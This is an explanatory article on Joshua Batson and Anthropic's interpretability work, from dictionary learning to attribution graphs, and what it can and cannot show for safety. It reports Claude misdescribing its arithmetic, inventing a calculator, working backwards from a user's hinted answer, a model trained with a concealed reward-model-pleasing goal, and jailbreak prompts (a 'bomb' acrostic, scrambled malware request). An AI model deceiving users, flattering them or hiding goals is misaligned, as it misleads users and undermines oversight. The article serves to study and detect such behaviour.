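# Joshua Batson on what interpretability can and cannot yet deliver for AI safety

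## 2023 and 2024: finding concepts inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model computes its outputs, by examining its internal numbers as well as its behaviour. Safety researchers want it because a model that does well in tests may be right for reasons that stop holding in a new situation, or may have learned to behave well only when someone is checking. Joshua Batson leads the work on tracing computations inside language models at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His views on what interpretability can and cannot do for safety grew out of two papers that Anthropic published in October 2023 and May 2024.

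Batson worked in mathematics and then biology before joining Anthropic. In *Inside the Mind of an AI Model*, a 2025 episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, the host says Batson earned a doctorate in mathematics at MIT, and Batson describes spending the next seven years in biology research, "doing the computer parts". Part of that work was on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute.

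Few statements by Batson alone are on record from 2023 and 2024. The best evidence for those years is the two papers, but each had more than twenty authors, so no single sentence in them can be taken as Batson's personal view. Batson's comments on the work, quoted below, date from 2025.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, adds and multiplies them, applies a threshold and passes on the result. The model then outputs a score for every word that could come next. Anyone who has the model can print out every number in this process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a Stanford lecture from spring 2025, Batson called this kind of explanation unsatisfying because nobody can use it to work out what the model will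 or won't do.

In the podcast *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson explained that an engineer wrote each line of ordinary software and can step through the lines to see which one ran. But nobody wrote the steps that a language model follows. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusted the model's numbers until its predictions improved. In the Stanford lecture, Batson described models as "grown, not built", with the architecture as a scaffold, the data as nutrients and the training objective as the sun.

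Researchers can sometimes tell what a single neuron in an image model represents by looking at what makes it fire, and they have found neurons for cars and for eyes. This mostly doesn't work in language models. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Their explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because most concepts are rare, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mean little until they are combined into words.

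Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition, but its neurons still had more than one meaning. A toy model shows why. It has one neuron, which is either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, so anyone who wants clean concepts has to extract them after training.

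### Dictionary learning

The extraction method is dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that tends to appear with one recognisable concept or function. Write **x** for the list of numbers at one point in the model while it processes one word. The method approximates **x** as a weighted sum:

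$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a fixed offset, each **d**ᵢ is the pattern that belongs to feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active, which is never below zero. *F* is the number of features, usually far more than the length of **x**. In the 2024 version, training looks for patterns and strengths that minimise

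$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for that sparsity. The second term is necessary because the task is to recover a long list of numbers from a short one, which is possible only when nearly all the entries in the long list are zero.

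Anthropic settled on a small network called a sparse autoencoder to solve this problem, although the mathematical literature has more sophisticated methods. Batson told the Stanford audience that the team spent a few months on those methods before finding that scale mattered more. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract information that the model itself cannot use.

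The objective depends only on the activity **x**, not on what the model then does with it. So if a feature that researchers label "Arabic" also pushes the model towards writing Arabic, that is independent evidence for the label.

### The one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, about the smallest that researchers could not already explain. The autoencoders, which had between 512 and 131,072 features, learned from 8 billion samples of the model's activity. Most of the analysis concerns a run with 4,096 features.

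The test of the Arabic-script feature is a fair example of the standard of proof. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active, and 98% of the places where it was strongly active. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. No neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers say they picked this feature and a few others because they were easy to check.

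To judge how interpretable the typical feature was, the researchers had a person score samples of text without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the scorer could not even form a guess about it. The median feature sample scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The scorer was one of the paper's authors and the sample covered only 162 features and neurons, but two automated tests, in which Claude wrote and checked the explanations, also found features more interpretable than neurons.

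Batson helped to draft the paper and analyzed universality, or whether the same features appear in different models. The team trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point. For each feature in the first model, Batson looked for the feature in the second whose activity matched it best. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, and the Arabic feature's best match had a correlation of 0.91. This is evidence that features are not accidents of one training run, though according to the paper, two models with the same design and data are the easiest case. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the core results on another one-layer model.

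The team tested how much of the model the features accounted for by replacing the layer's real activity with the reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer gave to its predictions, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues said that how much the features accounted for was the question they were least able to answer. They expected a long tail in which each further gain needs more and more features. They also thought an autoencoder for a large model might take more compute to train than the model itself.

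### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Until May 2024, it was unclear whether this method would work on a model that people used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which Batson again co-wrote, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The researchers trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activity at the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical word, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activity. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million words and word-pieces, which left about 12 million that did.

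Much of the difficulty was engineering. Strad's *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability* summarises a video discussion among team members, without naming the speakers. The autoencoders no longer fitted on one processor, and shuffling the training data, which had grown to petabytes, slowed the experiments so much that the team had to redesign the procedure.

The features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar mistakes in C and Scheme, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned this feature up inside the running model, the model reported an error in correct code. They also turned it down on faulty code, and the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

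The feature that became famous responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fired on mentions of the bridge in languages including English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Batson said it also fired on a description of driving from San Francisco to Marin, a trip that crosses the bridge, even though the description didn't mention the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

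Anthropic then put a version with the feature amplified online for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude. Batson told *What's Your Problem?* that someone who asked for a recipe to make for a date might get pasta the colour of a Pacific sunset and a recommendation to eat it with a view of the bridge. It was a stunt, and Batson did not object when the host called it one, but it showed the public that the feature causally affected what the model wrote.

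The feature's name may overstate how specific it is, however. Robert Aizi, an outside commentator who admired the work, argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that labels based on the strongest examples give "a false sense of security", because most of the time that this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported a milder problem, that the feature nearly always indicated the bridge when strongly active but also responded weakly to other landmarks and similar bridges. They argued that strong activity has the most influence on the output. That is a reasonable defence if the feature is used to steer a model, but it is less reassuring if the feature is used as an alarm, because any weak, irrelevant activity could be a false positive.

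### Features for deception, and features nobody found

The 2024 paper also reported safety-relevant features for deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons, and hidden backdoors in code. Intervening on several of them had the expected effects. When researchers turned a feature for secrecy up to five times its maximum, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user.

In another case, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, which its design does not allow, and the model replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before that reply. Setting the feature to twice its usual maximum made the model repeat the word and explain that it could not forget. Templeton and colleagues found this feature without looking for it, which they considered an advantage of dictionary learning over methods that require researchers to decide in advance what to search for.

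They wrote that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and that a model trained on a vast body of human text will have patterns for betrayal and killer robots because human text is full of both. When they asked the model about itself, a feature for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity became active. This does not show that the model has a malicious goal, since the same feature might be active when a model explains that it is harmless. They concluded that no feature had yet proved useful for safety, but that many looked plausibly useful. The paper's evidence supports this conclusion, since it contains demonstrations on chosen prompts but no test of whether a deception feature could distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones in ordinary use.

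The search also missed many features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got a feature depended on how common it was in the training data. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion words needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. The researchers thought their collection was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. Finding every feature at every layer would take more computing power than training the model had. Batson told *What's Your Problem?* that the 30 million or so features were enough to see a lot, "though far from everything".

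This gap matters for safety because a dictionary built on frequency would tend to lack rare patterns of behaviour, including dangerous ones. Searching it and finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such pattern.

### What a feature leaves out

Even a complete list of the model's features would not show how it uses them to produce an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones the answer, Sacramento, depended on. The five with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Yet the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A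 feature's activity is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is using it, and even ranking the features by their effect does not show how Bryant led to California or California to Sacramento.

Batson was already working on that problem. In March 2024, two months before the paper appeared, he published a short note with Brian Chen and Andy Jones on using features to identify circuits, the chains of influence between parts of a model.

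The team had been happy with the features it found in the dictionary stage, but by the time of the Stanford lecture, Batson found "something very unsatisfying" in them. They did not show how the model arrives at the Golden Gate Bridge from the words it receives, or what it then does with the result. Batson described a set of features as a cross-section that gives "the what" without the why or the how. To get those, the team had to connect the features to one another, from the first word of the prompt to the output. This became the work on attribution graphs that the team published in 2025.

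## Spring 2025: the case for interpretability as a safety check

In the Stanford lecture, Batson showed a joke image of an AI with far too many fingers accepting a design job. Newer image models draw five fingers per hand, but developers fixed the count without finding out why the extra ones appeared. Batson worries that such fixes remove the faults people can see and leave others behind. A model may do well on simple tasks because it has learned something true, or because training has suppressed its mistakes where people look. In the second case, it might still make mistakes like the extra fingers at the edge of its abilities. By then people would have delegated many decisions to it, and the mistakes would be in "the corner you can no longer verify".

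On What's Your Problem?, Batson described a similar pattern in language models. One version in development has a habit of hacking its tests, the developers fix that, and a later version seems to have split personalities. Batson's case for looking inside models rests on the point that if a finished model has hidden faults, tests that people can grade will not find them. These examples do not prove that any given model has such faults.

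On March 27, 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how to look inside a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method. Batson and 26 colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which has the same title as the lecture. Batson was a core contributor to both papers and the contact for both, but not the first author of either. The papers and Batson's talks that spring proposed three safety uses: checking a model's stated reasoning, catching deception and auditing for hidden goals.

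### How an attribution graph works

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have seen the sentence in training and memorised the ending. Batson told Frazier and colleagues that you can't tell which from the answer alone. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output. The team makes one in four stages.

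The first stage is to build a replacement model, an approximate copy in which features take the place of neurons. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The dictionaries of 2024 rebuilt the model's activity at a single point. The 2025 features take what goes into a block of neurons and predict what comes out, so they imitate a step of the computation. If **x**^ℓ is the activity going into layer ℓ, then

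$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here **a**^ℓ lists how active each feature is, JumpReLU sets weak activations to zero, and **ŷ**^ℓ estimates the output of the neurons at that layer. The matrices W are learned in training. Because of the sum, a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one, which avoids near-copies of it in successive layers. The training objective is much like that of the 2024 dictionaries. The copy of Haiku used 30 million features.

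For each prompt, the team reuses the original model's attention patterns and adds error nodes for any activity the features fail to reproduce. With those corrections, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It may still produce that output by a different mechanism, so the fourth stage is necessary.

Next the team traces influence backwards from the output. With attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

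$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activity of the source feature, and w is the strength of its connection to the target. The input to any feature is the sum of the arrows that point at it, so the researchers can start at "Austin", find which features contributed to that word, and then find what contributed to those features. Roughly a hundred features are active at each word and a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduced the behaviour explained by a fifth.

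The third stage is manual. For each surviving feature, researchers read the texts on which it is active and give it a label, then group features that do the same job on this prompt. One Texas feature responds to the state's politics and courts, and another to phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas". Both go into a group called "Texas" because the difference doesn't matter here. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. Batson was relaxed about this in the lecture, saying that the features are one way to break up the network and not necessarily the right way.

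In the finished graph, Dallas features feed Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The team tested this by turning features up or down in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Georgia features produced "Atlanta" and Byzantine Empire features produced "Constantinople", although features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be turned up more.

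The swap is the best evidence of the four stages. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the intervention technique holds the earlier layers fixed, which guarantees that certain effects on features will match the graph. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in what the model wrote. A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain why the model wrote "Sacramento" after the swap.

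The model also took a shortcut. The graph has a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, and Batson told the Stanford audience that the model answers "Austin" even to the nonsensical prompt "the capital of Dallas is". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the model as combining facts rather than regurgitating an answer. The paper itself reports both a Texas step and the shortcut. In a later follow-up by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen, Batson and colleagues describe the same mixture in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model.

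### Checking a model's stated reasoning

When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got there, it replies that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph shows a different method. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another computes only the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the estimate and the last digit to get 95.

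When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the answer and added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. The researchers warned against reading too much into the exact figures.

The addition feature was also active outside arithmetic prompts, just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Batson worked out why. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume zero would date from 1959, and 59 plus 36 is 95. When the team replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does addition in whatever context requires it.

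The description "addition table" is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues note other research in which language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. They worry that the replacement features may "shatter" such a shape into many separate table entries. But neither account involves carrying a 1, so Claude's explanation matches neither.

Batson thinks the mismatch arose because the model learned to add and to describe addition separately, and nothing in training connected the description to the method. Its training text is full of people describing how they carry the 1, so it learned to describe that. But to predict the year in a sentence such as "in 1971 this happened, and 17 years later, in…", it had to do the sum at once, without writing out any steps.

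In this example, the explanation came after the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, could be more reliable because the model can use the steps it has written. The *Biology* paper tested this with harder maths. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps were faithful, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64. When another needed the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't compute unaided, it claimed to have used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, only what looked like a guess.

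In a third version, the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (in radians, it is about 0.755), then multiplied by 5 and agreed with the user. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by the 5 in the last step, which gave the model the cosine it needed to reach the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

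Batson said in the lecture that the honest and the backward working look the same on the page, since both look like maths. The researchers also changed the number in the user's hint, a check that required no access to the model's internals. Claude's reasoning on the cosine problem ended at whatever answer the user had suggested, while on the square root problem it got 8 for the root of 64 every time.

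In the hint case, a simple test from outside the model could have exposed the problem, so Batson's claim on *What's Your Problem?* that there is "no other way to tell except by looking inside" is too strong. Two weeks earlier, he had recommended outside tests to Frazier and colleagues. If a model were deciding legal cases, a tester could rerun it with a fact changed or left out and see whether the decision changed. A tester could also have one model write down the relevant facts and a second decide from that text alone, though a biased first model might slant its account. But a graph can point to the hint from a single run, before anyone suspects it, while a tester who changes inputs has to guess which ones matter.

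The experiment only partly showed that advantage, because the researchers chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. They called the example somewhat artificial and did not establish whether the method could detect unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use. They could not explain why the model used the hint at all. Batson suspected that attention largely determines which strategy the model uses, and the method doesn't explain attention.

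### Catching deception

When the host of What's Your Problem? suggested that Claude had lied about its addition, Batson said he thought of it as "less malicious than lying". He thought the model didn't know how it had done the sum and confabulated a plausible account, as people often do. He was less careful about the hint case in the lecture, saying that "sometimes the model is lying to you". The paper describes the hint case as motivated reasoning and the invented calculator as bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

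Batson argued that asking a model more questions won't fix the problem, whatever it is called. If a developer trains a model to explain how it reaches its answers, the developer still has to check whether the explanations are true. Asking the model only produces another statement to check, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Batson called interpretability the "backstop" because researchers can see the computation and intervene in it. He suggested that they might train a model to describe its computation as they had found it by looking inside, and use the same tools to measure whether training for honesty was working. He raised this idea in an interview, and no experiment had tested it yet.

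The argument is right that a model's account of itself isn't enough to show that the account is true. But a check has to be more reliable than the thing it checks, and a graph can also be wrong, because it is built from an approximate copy of the model and people choose its labels. Interventions reduce that risk for the parts of the graph that researchers test, but they don't help with mechanisms that are missing from the graph.

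These cases are also far from strategic deception. A strategically deceptive model would represent the truth, aim to make someone believe something else, and choose its words for that purpose. In the addition case, nothing suggests that Claude represented its own method and hid it. In the hint case, it had no true cosine to conceal. The important features in that graph are arithmetical: 4, 5, division and 0.8. The researchers wondered whether features for flattery played a part, but their graphs did not show any. Lindsey and colleagues still list as an open question whether anyone can distinguish a model that deliberately rationalises an answer from one that is mistaken.

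Both cases also involve comparing a model's account of its steps with the steps it actually took. A strategic lie might concern something else, such as what the model intends to do later or what it found in a file. Detecting such a lie would require finding what the model represents as true, which the tracing experiments did not attempt.

They did find something like one ingredient, an internal target that shapes the words leading up to it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, whereas Batson had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They then inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word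 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and Batson called the rhyming a "kind of silly" example of the planning he wanted to understand in larger tasks.

Looking inside a model can also clear it of bad intent. The team studied a prompt that asks Claude to join the first letters of four words, which spell "bomb", and to explain how to make one. Claude spelled the word and began to comply, then stopped and refused. The *Biology* paper reports that Claude had assembled the word letter by letter, without the features for bombs that a direct request activates, and recognised the request as harmful only after it had started to answer. Its output alone might have suggested that it had knowingly complied. Batson said the finding persuaded Anthropic to train more on examples in which the model cuts itself off. This case had the clearest practical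 effect of those described here, although the problem it revealed was slow recognition rather than concealment.

### Auditing for hidden goals

Researchers had to make their own example of a model that does hide something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude with a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it. The goal was to get high ratings from reward models, the auxiliary models that score a language model's answers during training. Batson's team then used this version of Claude for a case study in the *Biology* paper.

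Marks and colleagues planted the goal in two stages. First they trained the model on invented documents, including an account of a fictional Oxford study, about quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as liking chocolate in recipes and poems followed by a verse about the poem. Then they trained the model to act on some of these quirks and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act more often on quirks it had only read about, such as the extra verse. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. According to Anthropic, the model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers found features for it using interpretability methods.

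To trace how the goal worked, Batson and colleagues trained a new set of 10 million features on this model. One feature represented the quirks described in the fictional study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the study or its quirks came up. But it was active in all of 100 short conversations formatted as a user talking to an assistant, whatever the subject. Without that format, it was active in only one of the same 100 messages, a request for a poem.

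Suppressing this feature and several related ones changed the model's behaviour:

| Request | Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Starts an extra verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Adds advice to call 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| The same list | Adds encouragement to vote | 56% | 0% |

The hidden goal only partly explained the chocolate quirk. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Turning down the features for the hidden goal changed the answer to "vegetables", but most of the influence on the original answer came from paths that ran directly from general recipe features to that word. Marks and colleagues had trained this quirk directly, which seems to have made the behaviour largely independent of the goal. An auditor who removed such a goal could therefore not assume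 that the behaviour would stop.

The case study has a large limitation as a test of auditing, because the researchers already knew the goal, which documents had described it and which requests would bring it out. Their results show that the features represent the goal and help cause the behaviour, but not how often someone without that knowledge would have found the goal.

The goal was also unusually easy to find because Marks and colleagues had described it in documents, and the text used to train the features included those documents. A feature therefore had a distinct concept to capture, and the researchers could use the documents to work out what the feature meant. These conditions may not hold outside the laboratory. A goal that arises unplanned, because training happened to reward some behaviour, might have no document that describes it. It might be spread over many features, or resemble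 the chocolate habit more than the general aim. The *Biology* paper leaves open whether the method can find subtler goals that specific training documents do not describe.

The researchers were surprised that the features for the planted goal were active in every conversation, even where the quirks were irrelevant. They suggested that auditors could list and inspect whatever features are tied to the assistant's role. This could help with unplanned goals, because auditors would not have to guess the goal in advance. Batson made the related argument on What's Your Problem? that broad questions, such as which goal a model is pursuing, may be answerable long before anyone understands the details of its arithmetic. The discovery of the planted goal supports that hope, but it is a single case, and the conditions were favourable.

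The researchers were more cautious about what an audit would prove if it found nothing. They thought there was a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that mattered, so a clean result would justify only "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous".

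## What the 2025 tools leave unexplained

That caution about clean results makes sense because the method often fails. During the Stanford lecture, someone asked how carefully the team had selected its examples. Batson answered that for about 40% of the prompts they tried, they could see "some non-trivial part of what's going on". The *Biology* paper, which Batson co-wrote, reports that the graphs gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

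Both figures can be right, because they use different standards. A prompt counts towards the 40% if its graph shows one recognisable step, even if the rest makes no sense. It counts towards the quarter only if the researchers felt satisfied with what they had learned. A graph that showed Claude recognising a history question, but not how it picked the date, might meet only the lower standard. Both figures are rough, and they describe prompts that the team chose to try, which may not resemble what users ask.

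Even when the method succeeds, it explains only a small fraction of what the model does on a prompt. The paper presents its case studies as existence proofs and calls them "undoubtedly a biased sample". They are good evidence that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme or works backwards from a hint, but they don't show how often it does. A safety auditor would want to know what share of dangerous behaviours the method would reveal, and neither figure estimates that.

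### How well the copy matches the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its value depends on how closely that copy resembles the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in several ways, the harshest of which was to run the copy without corrections and see whether it chose the same next word. For a small 18-layer research model, the best copy did so 50% of the time. The researchers left out easy words by testing only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the copy would probably do better on ordinary text.

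The features also failed to reproduce some of the neurons' output. The error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model people used, even though the copy of Haiku had three times as many features.

Two further scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit, measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error. In one example, the research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so about two-fifths of the influence on the answer began in error nodes. These scores are for that one graph and are not averages.

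A copy can also reach the right output through steps the original doesn't use. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the copy and the original in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The differences grew considerably over more layers. Individual links did better in another test, on 20 prompts. The influence the graph predicted between two features had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching one of them off. These results are a reason to trust a short link in a graph more than a long chain of links.

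### Why error nodes have no causes

Let **y** be the real output of a block of neurons at one word. The features reproduce part of it, and the error **e** is whatever remains:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i* and **d**ᵢ is its pattern. A later feature *t* reads this output through its own weights **w**ₜ, so the input it receives is

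$$\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i\,(\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

The researchers know **y** and the features' contribution, so they can find **e** by subtraction and calculate exactly how much it affects feature *t*. But subtraction doesn't show where **e** came from, so error nodes, in the paper's words, "pop out of nowhere". To draw an arrow into a node, the researchers need a rule that connects that node to earlier activity. The features supply such rules, but the error is what is left of **y** after those rules are applied. Neurons in the original model produced the error, but the graph has no readable units to represent its causes.

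Suppose, using invented numbers, that a block of neurons outputs (5, 3, 20), and that a later feature for refusing a request adds the first two numbers and ignores the third. The feature's input is then 8.

| Source | Share of the output | Input to the refusal feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Weapons" feature | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| "Question" feature | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| "English text" feature | (0, 0, 20) | 0 |
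| Error | (2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| Total | (5, 3, 20) | 8 |

Half of the push towards refusal comes from the error. The error might represent a suspicion that the user is lying, or a dozen weak associations, and the graph would look the same either way. Yet the error is less than 2% of the block's output, measured by squared size, because the features reproduce the large third number perfectly. Features with a low average error, like the scores above, can therefore still fail to explain a particular decision.

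In a worse case, this time a real one, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing malware with the letters scrambled, and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They weren't surprised, because the features were learned from ordinary text and this prompt was unlike it. But attackers often write strange prompts on purpose, and an auditor would particularly want to understand how the model responds to those.

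### How a model chooses what to do

Leaving out some details, the information that attention brings to word *i* is

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,V\mathbf{x}_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto \exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j)$$

The matrix *V* determines what information moves from word *j* to another word, and the weight α determines how much. The model calculates α by comparing a list of numbers **q** at the receiving word with a list **k** at word *j*. An attribution graph takes α as given, so it can show that information moved between the two words, but not why α had the value it did.

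In one of the paper's examples, Claude is given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and picks option B, 1945. The graph attributes the answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". It doesn't show how Claude identified 1945 as correct, which is what the graph was meant to explain. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these affected its answer. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

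In the lecture, Batson called leaving out attention expedient and said that it "loses a lot". A feature needs the activity at only one word to imitate a block of neurons, but it would need the activity at every word to imitate attention. The team also didn't know what a readable replacement for attention should look like, since it would have to move information and transform it.

The gap matters most when a model has more than one way to answer. In the hint case, Claude could try to do the maths or work backwards from the user's answer. Batson guessed that it starts on both, and the one it is more confident in "shouts louder". He said that if attention makes the choice, as he suspected, the team would be "totally blind" to it.

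Many behaviours that worry safety researchers involve such a choice. A model that behaves well only during tests needs the ability to behave well, the ability to misbehave, and something that switches between them. A graph might show either behaviour clearly but omit the switch. Interventions might not reveal it either, because the team also held attention fixed in those experiments.

A related problem is that the graphs normally include only active features, while inactive ones can be part of the explanation. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude says basketball, but it declines to answer about Michael Batkin, whom the researchers invented. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. So Claude answers the question about Jordan partly because the features for being unable to answer are inactive. The researchers found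 this mechanism by comparing the two prompts. An auditor investigating why a model failed to refuse a dangerous request would also be looking for features that didn't activate, among tens of millions of inactive ones, and might have no matching prompt to compare.

### The work of reading a graph

Batson says that starting a graph takes about 60 seconds of a researcher's time. When the method works, according to the *Biology* paper, a trained person reading the graph can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking that picture can take longer. Anthropic put the total at a few hours per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words, and noted that the reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words.

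Each graph also explains only one word of output. If a careful reading took an hour, tracing every word of a thousand-word answer would take a thousand hours, or about half a working year. Most words don't matter, so in practice an auditor would trace only a few. But the auditor would have to know which ones matter, and a model's text may show no sign of a hidden objective.

The labels are another source of mistakes. Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several addition features when they relied on example texts alone. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding 6 and 9. They expected far more trouble with the many kinds of refusal, which researchers cannot test exhaustively.

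Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Sometimes a general feature has gaps because narrower features cover those cases. For example, a feature for US cities might leave out New York and Los Angeles. If a deception feature had similar gaps, an auditor who watched only that feature would miss some deception.

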